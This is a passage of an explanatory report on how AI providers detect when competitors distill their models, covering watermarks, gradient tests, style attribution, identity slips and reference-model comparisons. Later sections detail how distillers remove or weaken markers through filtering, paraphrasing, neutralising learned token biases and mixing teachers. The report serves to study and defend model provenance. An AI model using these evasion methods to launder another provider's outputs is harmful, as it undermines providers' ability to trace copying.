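These numbers are manageable for the open-weight test. If the answers in the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.7 billion tokens, and the provider could run the suspected model on as many of them as it needed. In a black-box test, the provider has to buy every token from the company it suspects.

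### Choosing words that the student will learn

A provider can try to make the watermark easier to learn instead of collecting more text. An ordinary green-list watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including unlikely ones that a student would rarely write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by their expected effect on a student that trains on them.

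The provider doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. At each position, it wants to know which token, if the stand-in trained on it, would do most to raise the total probability of green tokens. Calculating this exactly would require a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that training on one token changes the scores of the others in a uniform way, which is strictly true only if training changes just the model's last layer. The amount added to a token's logit is then λ times

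$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

Here *q*ₜ is the stand-in's probability for token *t*, *g*ₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and *L* is the combined probability of all green tokens. The provider sets the strength λ.

If "gray" (50%) and "cloudy" (5%) from the SynthID-Text example are green, and "overcast" (30%) and "gloomy" (15%) are red, then *L* is 0.55. "Gray" gets 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, "cloudy" gets 0.0225, and "overcast" gets −0.165. An ordinary green list would have favoured "gray" and "cloudy" equally. When the stand-in gives one token nearly all the probability, every value is close to zero, so the watermark mostly leaves digits and names unchanged.

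The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in and the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. To measure error rates, the researchers trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest case, the student was a different model from the stand-in (Llama-3.2-3B), and the tester saw only the student's text and did not have the answers the student had trained on. The new method flagged 55% of the marked students and none of the unmarked ones. An ordinary green list flagged 24% of the marked students.

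The test produced no false positives among 100 student models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the results. A provider that tested many companies' models would need better evidence.

The watermark also made the teacher's answers much less accurate. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the ordinary green list. It solved about 80% at a milder setting, so the strength used in this test lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. No provider could impose that on all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only requests that look like distillation, which would spare other customers but leave part of the distiller's data unmarked. When they mixed marked and unmarked answers, the evidence weakened as the marked share fell, and at small shares the new method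 had no advantage over the ordinary green list.

The study's formula for the p-value is more cautious than the usual one. If the tester observes a green share *g* over *n* different contexts, the formula gives

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

For 51% green tokens out of 40,000, the formula gives 0.0003, about ten times the value that corresponds to *z* = 4, but it doesn't rely on the normal approximation. Among the unmarked students, false alarms were never more frequent than the formula predicted.

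In the black-box version, the suspected model generates a single token after each context. Many of these contexts end partway through one of the teacher's answers, so the suspect's API would have to let the teacher's provider supply the beginning of an answer, which not every API does.

### Comparing gradients instead of counting tokens

Counting green tokens works only where exact windows recur, so it can't use most of what the student writes. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) look for a trace that doesn't depend on exact repetition. They compared a student trained on marked text with one trained on unmarked text from the same teacher. Both students' parameters had shifted in the direction common to any model that learns the task. The marked student's parameters had also shifted slightly in another direction specific to the key. They call the region where marked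 students end up a watermark basin.

A black-box tester can't see the suspect's parameters, but can use a small model of their own, called the probe. The tester calculates how the probe's parameters would have to change to make the probe more likely to produce the suspect's text. The test uses this change, which is called a gradient.

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts and averages the gradients they produce in the probe.
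2. It has the teacher answer 512 other prompts with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys drawn in the same way but never used for customers. It averages the gradients for each key.
3. It removes the 100 main directions in which the gradients of ordinary, unmarked models vary. These reflect the subject and the format of the answers, and they would drown out the key.
4. It measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and ranks the 1,000 keys.

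If the student never trained on the provider's marked text, the real key is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The p-value is that rank divided by 1,000, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each window length, starting from 24 models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. Each student learned from 1,900 mathematics traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote with the TextSeal watermark. The table compares the new test with the token-counting test on the same answers.

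| Window | Counting tokens, 1% false positives | Gradients, 1% false positives | Counting tokens, 0.1% false positives | Gradients, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 52% | 86% | 29% | 79% |
| 2 tokens | 29% | 78% | 12% | 66% |
| 3 tokens | 7% | 65% | 1.3% | 45% |

Most of the students that escaped detection had hardly learned the mathematics. Even with the longest window and the strictest threshold, the gradient test detected around 90% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 students, which solved about 90% of the test problems. The watermark did not noticeably reduce what students gained from the training. The gradient test also works with other watermarks. With SynthID-Text and a window of three, it detected 78% of 50 students at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while counting tokens detected 4%.

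Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, but the provider has to do this only once for each teacher. Testing a suspect then took about 1.6 hours, not including the cost of getting the suspect's answers.

The results depend on how closely the test matches the distillation. By default, the researchers tested the students with the same system prompt used in training, which a provider wouldn't normally know. With a neutral prompt and a window of three, the detection rate for the standard student, Qwen2.5-3B, was 45% at the strictest threshold, compared with 80% or more when the prompts matched. When they tested the same students on GSM8K's easier problems, the rate fell to 1%, and they detected none on programming or general conversation. A negative result is therefore evidence against distillation only in the subject tested.

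The detection rate fell from 88% to 22% when the distiller sampled the teacher's answers at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.0. A lower temperature makes the teacher pick likely words more consistently. The rate also varied with the teacher, from 30% for gpt-oss-120B to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A provider's key may also flag innocent models more often than the stated false-positive rate, because the ranking guarantees that rate only on average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of the unmarked models' outputs, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged about a quarter. Some of this spread is chance, since there were only 129 sets of outputs, but chance alone would rarely have produced a key above 13.5%. Before accusing anyone, a provider should run its own key on many models it knows to be innocent.

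### How far these students are from a competitor's model

The gradient test, like token counting, has trouble with diluted data. With a window of three and a 1% false-positive rate, it detected more than 90% of students when three quarters of their traces were marked. When a tenth or less were marked, it did no better than chance. The researchers kept the total at 1,900 traces, so a tenth was only 190. A company with millions of the teacher's answers might have a low marked share and still train on far more marked text than any of these students. None of the experiments tested that combination.

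All of the experiments are small in this respect. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about 1,800 times as many as Chang and colleagues gave each student. Chang's students also learned one subject from one teacher, and most of the recent experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. A company building a commercial model typically trains it on a huge collection of general text, fine-tunes it on many subjects with data from several sources, and then applies reinforcement learning.

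Training a student more thoroughly seems to give it more opportunity to learn the watermark, which could help the provider. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, updating all of the student's parameters left a much stronger trace than using a form of LoRA, and longer training also strengthened the trace. Increasing the student from 7 to 13 billion parameters, or the teacher from 7 to 65 billion, made little difference. In *Watermark Basins*, detection rose from 16% with the smallest LoRA setting to 100% with a much larger one.

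Independent checking has been limited so far. Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, of Meta, co-wrote *Watermark Basins*, *TextSeal* and the 2024 paper. Xu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland, also found that students inherit a green-list watermark, but the watermark had to be strong enough to harm the teacher's answers. None of these studies tested a commercial model that a provider had accused of distillation.

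They also all assume that the student trains on the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) addresses students that train only on the teacher's scores by putting the watermark in those scores. The watermark then appeared in the form of the students' answers and in how they solved problems, although they never saw an answer written by the teacher. To use this method, a provider would have to let a secret code influence its scores, and customers who pay for accurate grading would have reason to object.

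## Looking for a teacher's traces when nothing was planted

A provider that planted nothing can still look for natural fingerprints, the traits that pass from teacher to student on their own. If the student was trained before the provider began marking its answers, these traits are the only evidence of distillation in the student's behaviour. Outsiders and the accused company can look for them too.

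### Matching a student to its teacher's style

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the answers of five teachers: two Llama models, two from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma family. They then tried to use each student's answers to identify which of the five had taught it.

The obvious ways to identify the teacher failed. Comparing the student's answers with each candidate teacher's was barely better than guessing, with an average AUC of about 52%. The true teacher also did not reliably give its student's text a higher probability than the other candidates did.

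Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The film follows a" became determiner, noun, verb, determiner. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from the 50 most common four-word patterns. It was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used the words themselves was right 44% to 68% of the time.

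A provider can collect thousands of answers, but more answers only help if the classifier's errors don't all favour the same wrong teacher. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of classifier on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It traced nine of them to R1 with 200 mathematics prompts, but only one with 200 conversation prompts.

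Their own method, SCOUT, counts patterns of three to five parts of speech and averages them into a profile for each candidate. Some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everyone's, so SCOUT corrects for that:

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\right]$$

Here *δ*ᵢ(*S*,*T*) is the distance between suspect *S*'s answer to prompt *i* and candidate *T*'s profile. *μ*ᵢ(*T*) is the average distance between that profile and the other candidates' answers to the same prompt, and *σ*(*T*) is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest *Z* is the most likely teacher, but if the runner-up's *Z* is too close, SCOUT returns no match.

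SCOUT identified R1 from among ten candidates as the teacher of all twelve models, on both kinds of prompt. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training without any new R1 answers, so R1's style had survived that training. Some models' stylistic traits are easy to spot. For example, GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third", and an older Llama model wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 mathematics answers.

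Jang and colleagues also tested two groups of 19 students whose teachers they knew. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 students in mathematics and 15 in conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT did not name a teacher for any student. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 19 trials is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 15%.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

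The best-known natural fingerprint is the identity slip, in which a model identifies itself as another company's model. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes many reports of Moonshot's Kimi introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude, though according to its title, Kimi no longer does. People often argue that a model could have learned to call itself Claude only from Claude's answers.

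Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured these slips with a program that keeps rewriting prompts until a model contradicts its own identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another company's model in 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious answers. When the researchers excluded prompts that contained identity-related words, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7%.

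They also compared base models with the finished assistants made from them.

| Model | Slips, base model | Slips, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Base models learn mostly from web text, which is full of pasted ChatGPT conversations, and their developers haven't yet taught them their own names. That would be enough to produce slips without anyone collecting answers through an API, so the slips in the first column need not be a sign of heavier distillation, which is how Lee and colleagues interpret them. A lack of slips doesn't rule out distillation either. In the second column, Qwen's slips nearly disappeared after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning didn't change what the base model had learned from. A distiller that filters out the teacher's name may leave no slips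 at all.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models what they were, without a system prompt. They gave the right family but not the right version. Variengien suspects that models' descriptions of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. So a student that calls itself a particular version of Claude may not have trained on that version's answers.

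Identity slips are better evidence of distillation when they differ between two models from the same company. Lee and colleagues found that Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Alibaba could have trained both on much the same web text, so web text is a less convincing explanation for the difference. A public collection of Claude conversations could still account for it, so identity slips are a reason to investigate a model but don't prove distillation.

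### Similar answers and shared errors

Lee and colleagues also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama-3.1-70B. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24.

To check the measure, they trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Distillation can therefore raise the score, but so might anything else that makes two assistants write alike, such as similar instructions about tone and layout.

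Shared errors can be stronger evidence than shared correct answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. On a question with four options, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong one a third of the time. They would be extremely unlikely to produce the same wrong eight-digit number by chance. But models don't err independently if they learned a misconception from the same web pages, so a provider would need to know how often unrelated models make the same mistake before drawing any conclusion.

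### Comparing a model with its earlier version

With access to token probabilities, a tester can subtract some of this shared background. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give a candidate teacher's answers to both the suspect and an earlier model from the same line. They calculate

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where *ℓ* is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the teacher's answer *y* to prompt *x*, *S* is the suspect and *R* the earlier model. A high *f* means that the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher.

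Suppose a suspect's *ℓ* is 0.50 on Llama's answers and 0.70 on R1's. The lower value for Llama could mean that Llama was the teacher, or just that its text is easier to predict. If the earlier model's values were 0.52 and 1.00, then *ℓ* fell by 0.02 on Llama's text and 0.30 on R1's, which points to R1 as the teacher.

In the controlled experiment, this comparison identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. The suspect's probabilities alone identified the teacher for only two students. For one student that the researchers tracked during training, 32 examples from the teacher were enough to identify it.

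Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher proved harder. The researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates and counted how often the test still named one of the others. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did in five of 19 cases when they had used none of that teacher's students. When Jang and colleagues ran the method on their own mathematics students, it wrongly named a teacher in ten of 19 cases.

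The tester also needs the right text from the teacher. On real students of DeepSeek-R1, the method's accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the tester had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. An outsider would have this problem with any provider that hides its traces. The provider can test with its own traces, but if the distiller obtained only summaries, the summaries would be better.

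### Which released models resemble which teachers

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models or model families whose teachers, if any, are unknown. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which is also among the group's funders.

- **QwQ-32B**, from Alibaba's Qwen team, most resembled DeepSeek-R1, by a clear margin. R1 came out between the preview version of QwQ and the final one, so the timing fits.
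- **DeepSeek-R1** most resembled OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. It also favoured unusual Unicode characters, a habit of o1 that students trained on o1 had picked up. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a weaker form of it, although the researchers had chosen them as models unlikely to have trained on o1.
- **GPT-OSS**, OpenAI's own open-weight family, most resembled DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. The closest thing to an earlier version was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be a good reference.

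They call all these results preliminary and the GPT-OSS result highly uncertain. Rawat and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ were all influenced by o1, which is more likely than the literal reading of the GPT-OSS result, that OpenAI copied the Chinese companies. The QwQ result isn't evidence of API collection, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and anyone can generate its answers without using DeepSeek's API.

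Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested newer models using only their text. They adapted a small Qwen model separately to GPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked which adapted version best predicted a suspect model's writing. For six students with known teachers, this method attributed 63% to 94% of texts to the right family. The table shows the results for some models with no reported teacher. A text counts as unmatched if the unadapted Qwen model predicted it better than all three adapted versions did.

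| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
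| Granite-3.0-8B | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

Ko and colleagues report resemblance but don't accuse anyone of distillation. Some of their results fit the accusations of 2026. Anthropic named MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and the US agencies also named Z.AI, the maker of GLM. But Grok resembles GPT slightly more than DeepSeek's model does, and the agencies don't accuse xAI, the US company that makes Grok. Four South Korean models were also closest to GPT, with shares of 59% to 73%.

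The commercial models had much lower unmatched rates than the two comparison models, Falcon and Granite. This suggests distillation, but the rate may partly reflect how much a model writes like a polished modern assistant. Two of the students known to have trained on GPT's answers had rates of 11% and 30%, far above any of the commercial models. Falcon and Granite are small, older models, so comparing against them doesn't show whether a large recent model that never trained on the three families' outputs would also score near zero.

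The system may also be biased towards Claude. Ko and colleagues ran a separate test, with five model families and a different scoring rule, using versions newer than those the system had trained on. The system attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude.

### Naming the candidates and finding innocent models

The results of all these comparisons depend on which candidate teachers are included. Ko and colleagues' main comparison allows only three answers, so a model that learned from a fourth family is still assigned to one of the three unless its text matches none of them. SCOUT can decline to answer, but it was much worse at identifying the exact teacher when the candidates included closely related models. That may not matter to a provider if the related models are all its own, but it does if one belongs to another company, because the suspect may have trained on that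 company's model instead.

Public synthetic datasets cause the same confusion. Jang and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, fine-tuned it partly on answers from GPT-4o. Those developers also publish their training data, so another company's model could pick up GPT-4o's style by training on it, without the company opening an OpenAI account.

To learn how often such resemblance leads to a false accusation, a provider has to test models that it knows were not trained on its own model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) ran this kind of test on a large scale for a related problem, detecting models built from another model's weights. It compared suspects with a baseline of unrelated models, using benchmarks that covered over 600 models, and 90% to 95% of its accusations were correct. The other 5% to 10% were false, which is a high rate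 when each one accuses a developer. Distillation may be harder to detect, because a student trained only on its teacher's answers probably resembles the teacher less than a modified copy does.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained the control models themselves, one group on the teacher's reasoning traces and another only on reference answers. Comparing the suspect's score with the control models' scores gives a p-value. In one small experiment with a single teacher, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. A model trained on a different teacher's traces would be a harder and more realistic control.

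The number of controls limits how strong the result can be. If *b* of *n* innocent models resemble the teacher at least as much as the suspect does, the simplest estimate is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With 49 controls, *p* can't fall below 0.02, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 controls. In the gradient test for watermarks, Chang and colleagues got their 999 comparisons by drawing decoy keys instead of finding or training 999 innocent students.

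The formula also assumes that the suspect, if innocent, is just like the controls. Randomly drawn decoy keys nearly meet that condition. Control models would need to match the suspect's size, age and mix of public data without having been trained on the teacher's answers, and such models are hard to find. Rawat and colleagues couldn't be sure which recent models were free of such training, so for their controlled experiments they mostly paired models from different US companies, reasoning that legal restrictions make copying between them less likely.

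Natural fingerprints avoid the main drawbacks of planted markers. They add no odd phrases or failed tool calls to customers' answers, and a provider can look for them in a model released years ago. But the provider can't calculate the false-positive rate from a secret key. It has to estimate the rate by testing models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs, and the estimate is only as reliable as its collection of those models.

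## What removes or weakens a marker

Once a provider has sent its answers, the distiller can discard some, reword the rest, mix them with other companies' answers and keep training the student afterwards. Companies do some of this anyway when they build a model, so a marker can fade without anyone trying to remove it. To judge how robust a marker is, a provider needs to measure in each experiment both how much of the marker remained and how much of the teacher's ability the student still gained, because a removal method that also ruins the student is of little use to a distiller.

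### Filtering out anomalies

Filtering mainly threatens markers that stand out. A distiller can find a rare string or a call to a decoy tool without knowing what the provider planted, by looking for anything that recurs in unrelated answers or serves no purpose in them. Request markers are even easier to lose, because they depend on software the distiller controls. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies found that distillers automatically strip identifying metadata from their traffic.

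A provider should assume that a large distiller looks for markers before training, even though the summary of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory doesn't explain how distillers' checks for countermeasures work or whether those checks have caught anything. Experiments with an unsuspecting distiller may therefore overstate how well a marker survives.

A statistical watermark is much harder to filter out, because each answer looks ordinary to anyone without the key. Chang and colleagues ran 5,000 of their teacher's traces through a quality filter that kept only 1,900, and their gradient test still detected most students that had learned the task from those 1,900. The filter was meant to remove poor traces, not to detect a watermark. But discarding traces couldn't lower the marked share, because every trace carried the watermark.

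Ma and colleagues planted an association, a statement such as "x137 = 666", in a tenth of the traces, and tested a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign, whether or not it belonged to the marker. The provider's test still detected the association, perhaps because the rewriting model had sometimes phrased it differently. The students also lost more accuracy than under either of the other two attacks in the study, as expected when the equations are removed from mathematics traces. A more selective filter would probably do less damage, so this result is weak evidence about a distiller who can recognise an equation that doesn't belong.

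### Rewriting the answers before training

Rewriting weakens a statistical watermark because the watermark depends on exact runs of tokens. For example, when a watermark favors "gray" after "and", both words have to survive for the student to learn the preference. If a rewriter keeps each token with 70% probability, independently of the others, a watermark with a window of one preceding token survives at 49% of positions. With a window of two it survives at 34%, and with SynthID-Text's window of four at 17%. Real rewriters often keep whole phrases, so the losses may be smaller, but longer windows are still more fragile.

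*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to remove a watermark. In plain rewriting, a separate model paraphrases the teacher's answers before training. Targeted rewriting also steers the paraphrase away from words the watermark seems to favour. Neutralising leaves the training data unchanged and counteracts the student's learned preference for those words when the trained model generates text.

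The teacher, GLM-4-9B-chat, wrote 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. The table gives results for the student Llama-7B and watermarks with a window of one token. The p-values come from counting favoured tokens in 30,000 tokens of the student's text. MT-Bench is a test of written answers, scored out of ten. The student scored 2.64 before training.

| Treatment | Green list, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID-Text, p-value | SynthID-Text, MT-Bench |
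|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Plain rewriting | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted rewriting | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Neutralising | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Plain rewriting left strong evidence of the green list and erased more than 40% of what the student had gained from the teacher. Targeted rewriting removed the evidence, but also most of the gain. With a window of two tokens, plain rewriting was enough to hide the green list, raising the p-value over a million tokens from 2 × 10⁻²³ to 0.86. It also lowered the student's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test, to 38.7%, below the 41.8% the student had scored before training on the teacher's answers.

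Token counting did not detect SynthID-Text with a window of two, even when the distiller had not altered the answers. Pan and colleagues worked before the more sensitive gradient test appeared, so their figures show how to evade token counting but not necessarily other tests.

Their rewriter was Dipper, a 2023 paraphrasing model that may have been too weak to restate the teacher's answers without damaging them. Chang and colleagues used a general language model from the Qwen family and got the opposite result for quality.

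They rewrote the reasoning in every trace at one of three strengths, kept the final answers, and removed faulty traces with their usual filter. They trained 20 students for each combination of strength and window length. Students trained on the rewritten traces averaged over 77% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems at every strength, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the unchanged traces. This may be because the rewriter corrected or tidied some of the teacher's reasoning, as the larger rewriting model did in Ma and colleagues' work.

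The table shows how many students three tests detected at a 5% false-positive rate. Each range covers windows of one, two and three tokens.

| Rewriting | Gradient test on the student's text | Open-weight test with the teacher's original traces | Open-weight test with the rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 90–100% | 93–100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 5–33% | 53–55% | 87–100% |
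| Aggressive | 0–15% | 5–10% | 33–55% |

The lowest figures in the table are no better than chance. Even mild rewriting can weaken detection when a provider needs stronger evidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it cut detection by the gradient test from 85% to 25% with a window of three, but had no effect with a window of one.

A distiller who copies a leading commercial model may not do as well as the students in this experiment. The teacher had only 14 billion parameters, so a Qwen model may have been able to follow its reasoning fully. A distiller's own rewriter is presumably weaker than the model being copied and could lose details of the hardest solutions. But restating a solution is easier than finding it, and the accused companies have capable models of their own, so a provider can't count on rewriting to damage the student.

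### A trace the provider can no longer find

The last two columns of the table come from the same test on the same students and differ only in the text fed to the students. After moderate rewriting, the test detected about 55% of students when it used the teacher's original traces and 87% to 100% when it used the rewritten ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that moderate rewriting leaves the watermark in the student's weights and hides it only from tests that use the traces a provider can obtain.

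Suppose the teacher wrote "adding these up, the total is therefore 12", and the rewriter changed the first half but kept "is therefore 12". The student learned those last words after a different opening. If the provider tests the student with the original sentence, the preference may not appear because the student never trained on that context. The rewritten sentence recreates the context the student saw in training.

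Memorisation is a simpler explanation for part of this effect. A student that has partly memorised a passage will predict its words, including any green ones the rewriter left in place. Chang and colleagues, discussing a related experiment on further training, warn that a positive result of this kind shows memorised traces and doesn't show that the watermark survives in the weights. The same caution seems to apply here. Even so, a student that has memorised a rewritten copy of marked answers has trained on material derived from them.

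The rewritten text exists only on the distiller's computers, so without a leak or a court order the provider has to use its original answers, which are much less useful when the rewriting is stronger. A provider could try paraphrasing its stored answers with several likely models and testing the suspect model on the results. None of the experiments included this.

### Markers that don't depend on exact wording

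Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the traces made their planted association easier to detect. They suggest that paraphrasing reinforces the connection between trigger and target. A paraphraser can replace "therefore" with "so", but it will tend to copy x137 and 666 because they have no synonyms. The student is then trained on the same statement with different text around it.

The association also survived CDG-KD, a method designed to remove statistical watermarks during distillation. CDG-KD detects shifts in ordinary word choices, and a student that has learned the association shows no such shifts until it receives the trigger. CDG-KD also lowered the students' accuracy, because it replaces the teacher's traces with text from a weaker model.

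Ma and colleagues conclude that any intervention strong enough to make the marker much less detectable would also destroy the reasoning the distiller wanted. Their evidence is thin, because their rewriter was Parrot, a paraphrasing tool from 2021 that damaged the structure of the traces. The Qwen rewriter in the watermark experiment preserved the reasoning and even improved the students. A model that follows the argument of a solution might also leave out a statement the argument doesn't need. Ma and colleagues assumed that the distiller didn't know the planted text, but they didn't test a rewriter that could notice it was out of place.

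Yang and colleagues used Dipper to rewrite the users' prompts rather than the teacher's answers. This resembles a distiller sending many variants of one prompt template, and it can weaken a planted habit before the student is trained. The teacher's closing question appeared in 90.9% of answers to the original prompts but only 60.4% of answers to the reworded ones, which is 66.4% of the original rate.

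Students trained on the second set of answers saw fewer questions, so they would have asked fewer even if they had learned perfectly. To separate the two losses, Yang and colleagues write the share of the habit that a student keeps as

$$R_S = R_T \times R_{\mathrm{rel}}$$

where *R*_T is the share that the teacher keeps, here 0.664, and *R*_rel is how well the student holds on to the habit relative to the teacher.

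| Student | Relative to the teacher | Overall share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 89% | 59% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 112% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 65% | 43% |

The separation is useful because a provider can influence the teacher's share, for example by giving its model firmer instructions, and can test the change before release. It has no control over the student's share. The student figures are also unstable. Three training runs of Gemma on the reworded data produced questions in 34%, 52% and 58% of answers. When the teacher asked questions in only about a fifth of its answers, the students asked them at 21% to 81% of the teacher's rate.

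These results don't show whether the habit of closing with a question would survive rewriting of the answers. Yang and colleagues list testing this among the most pressing extensions of their work. A rewriter that shortens answers could easily drop the closing question, because it is a complete sentence in a predictable place.

### Neutralising the pattern after training

In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, neutralising was the only method that hid the watermark without harming the student. The distiller doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses. The method works because watermarks and useful knowledge affect a model's next word differently. For example, a watermark with a window of one token makes the same words more likely after "the" in every passage, while the effect of knowing chemistry or grammar depends on the whole passage.

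Pan and colleagues tested 1,000 passages that all ended in "the". Changes from ordinary training varied widely between passages, while changes from the watermark were nearly identical. Someone with copies of the student from before and after training can therefore average the changes over many passages, so that those from ordinary training mostly cancel out and the watermark remains. The regularity that lets a student learn the watermark also lets the distiller find it. Longer windows make the pattern harder to extract, but the student also learns less of it.

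Pan and colleagues describe the removal as thorough, but their figures suggest that some of the watermark remained. After neutralising, the p-value for the green list with a one-token window was 0.10 with 10,000 tokens of student text, 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000. A weak but real trace produces this kind of steady decline. If the decline continued, the test would reach *z* = 4 after about 100,000 tokens, compared with about 1,300 without neutralising. Needing about 70 times as much text matters in a black-box test, but the test is still feasible. After targeted rewriting, the p-value stayed around 0.7 however much text the researchers scored.

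Neutralising also happens only while the student generates text and doesn't change its weights. If the distiller publishes the weights, a provider can run the model without the added step and apply an open-weight test as usual. The method therefore mainly protects a distiller who sells access and keeps the model private.

### Mixing several teachers

The US agencies accuse the Chinese companies of copying several US models at once, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each provider's answers then make up only part of the training data, which weakens every provider's watermark, even if the distiller combined models only to get the best abilities of each.

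Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers with a green-list watermark and 100,000 with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ when used alone to 6 × 10⁻⁹ in the mixture, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Dilution explains most of this weakening, which they describe as watermarks colliding and counteracting each other. The green-list p-values correspond to a fall in *z* from about 10.9 to 5.7, roughly the drop expected when half as much of the data carries the mark. For SynthID-Text, *z* fell from 6.4 to 2.7. Scoring four to six times as much text would make up for these losses.

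The watermarks cancelled out when two teachers used exactly opposite keys, so that every word on one green list was on the other's red list. The p-value then rose to 0.28. Providers who draw their keys independently won't produce such a pair by accident, and a distiller can't choose their keys.

Detection became steadily harder as the number of teachers increased, each using its own random key, while the student's performance stayed about the same. With four equal sources, each provider would supply a quarter of the data and, by the same reasoning, would need about 16 times as much text. The gradient test also performs poorly when marked data is diluted, as the experiments with partly marked data showed.

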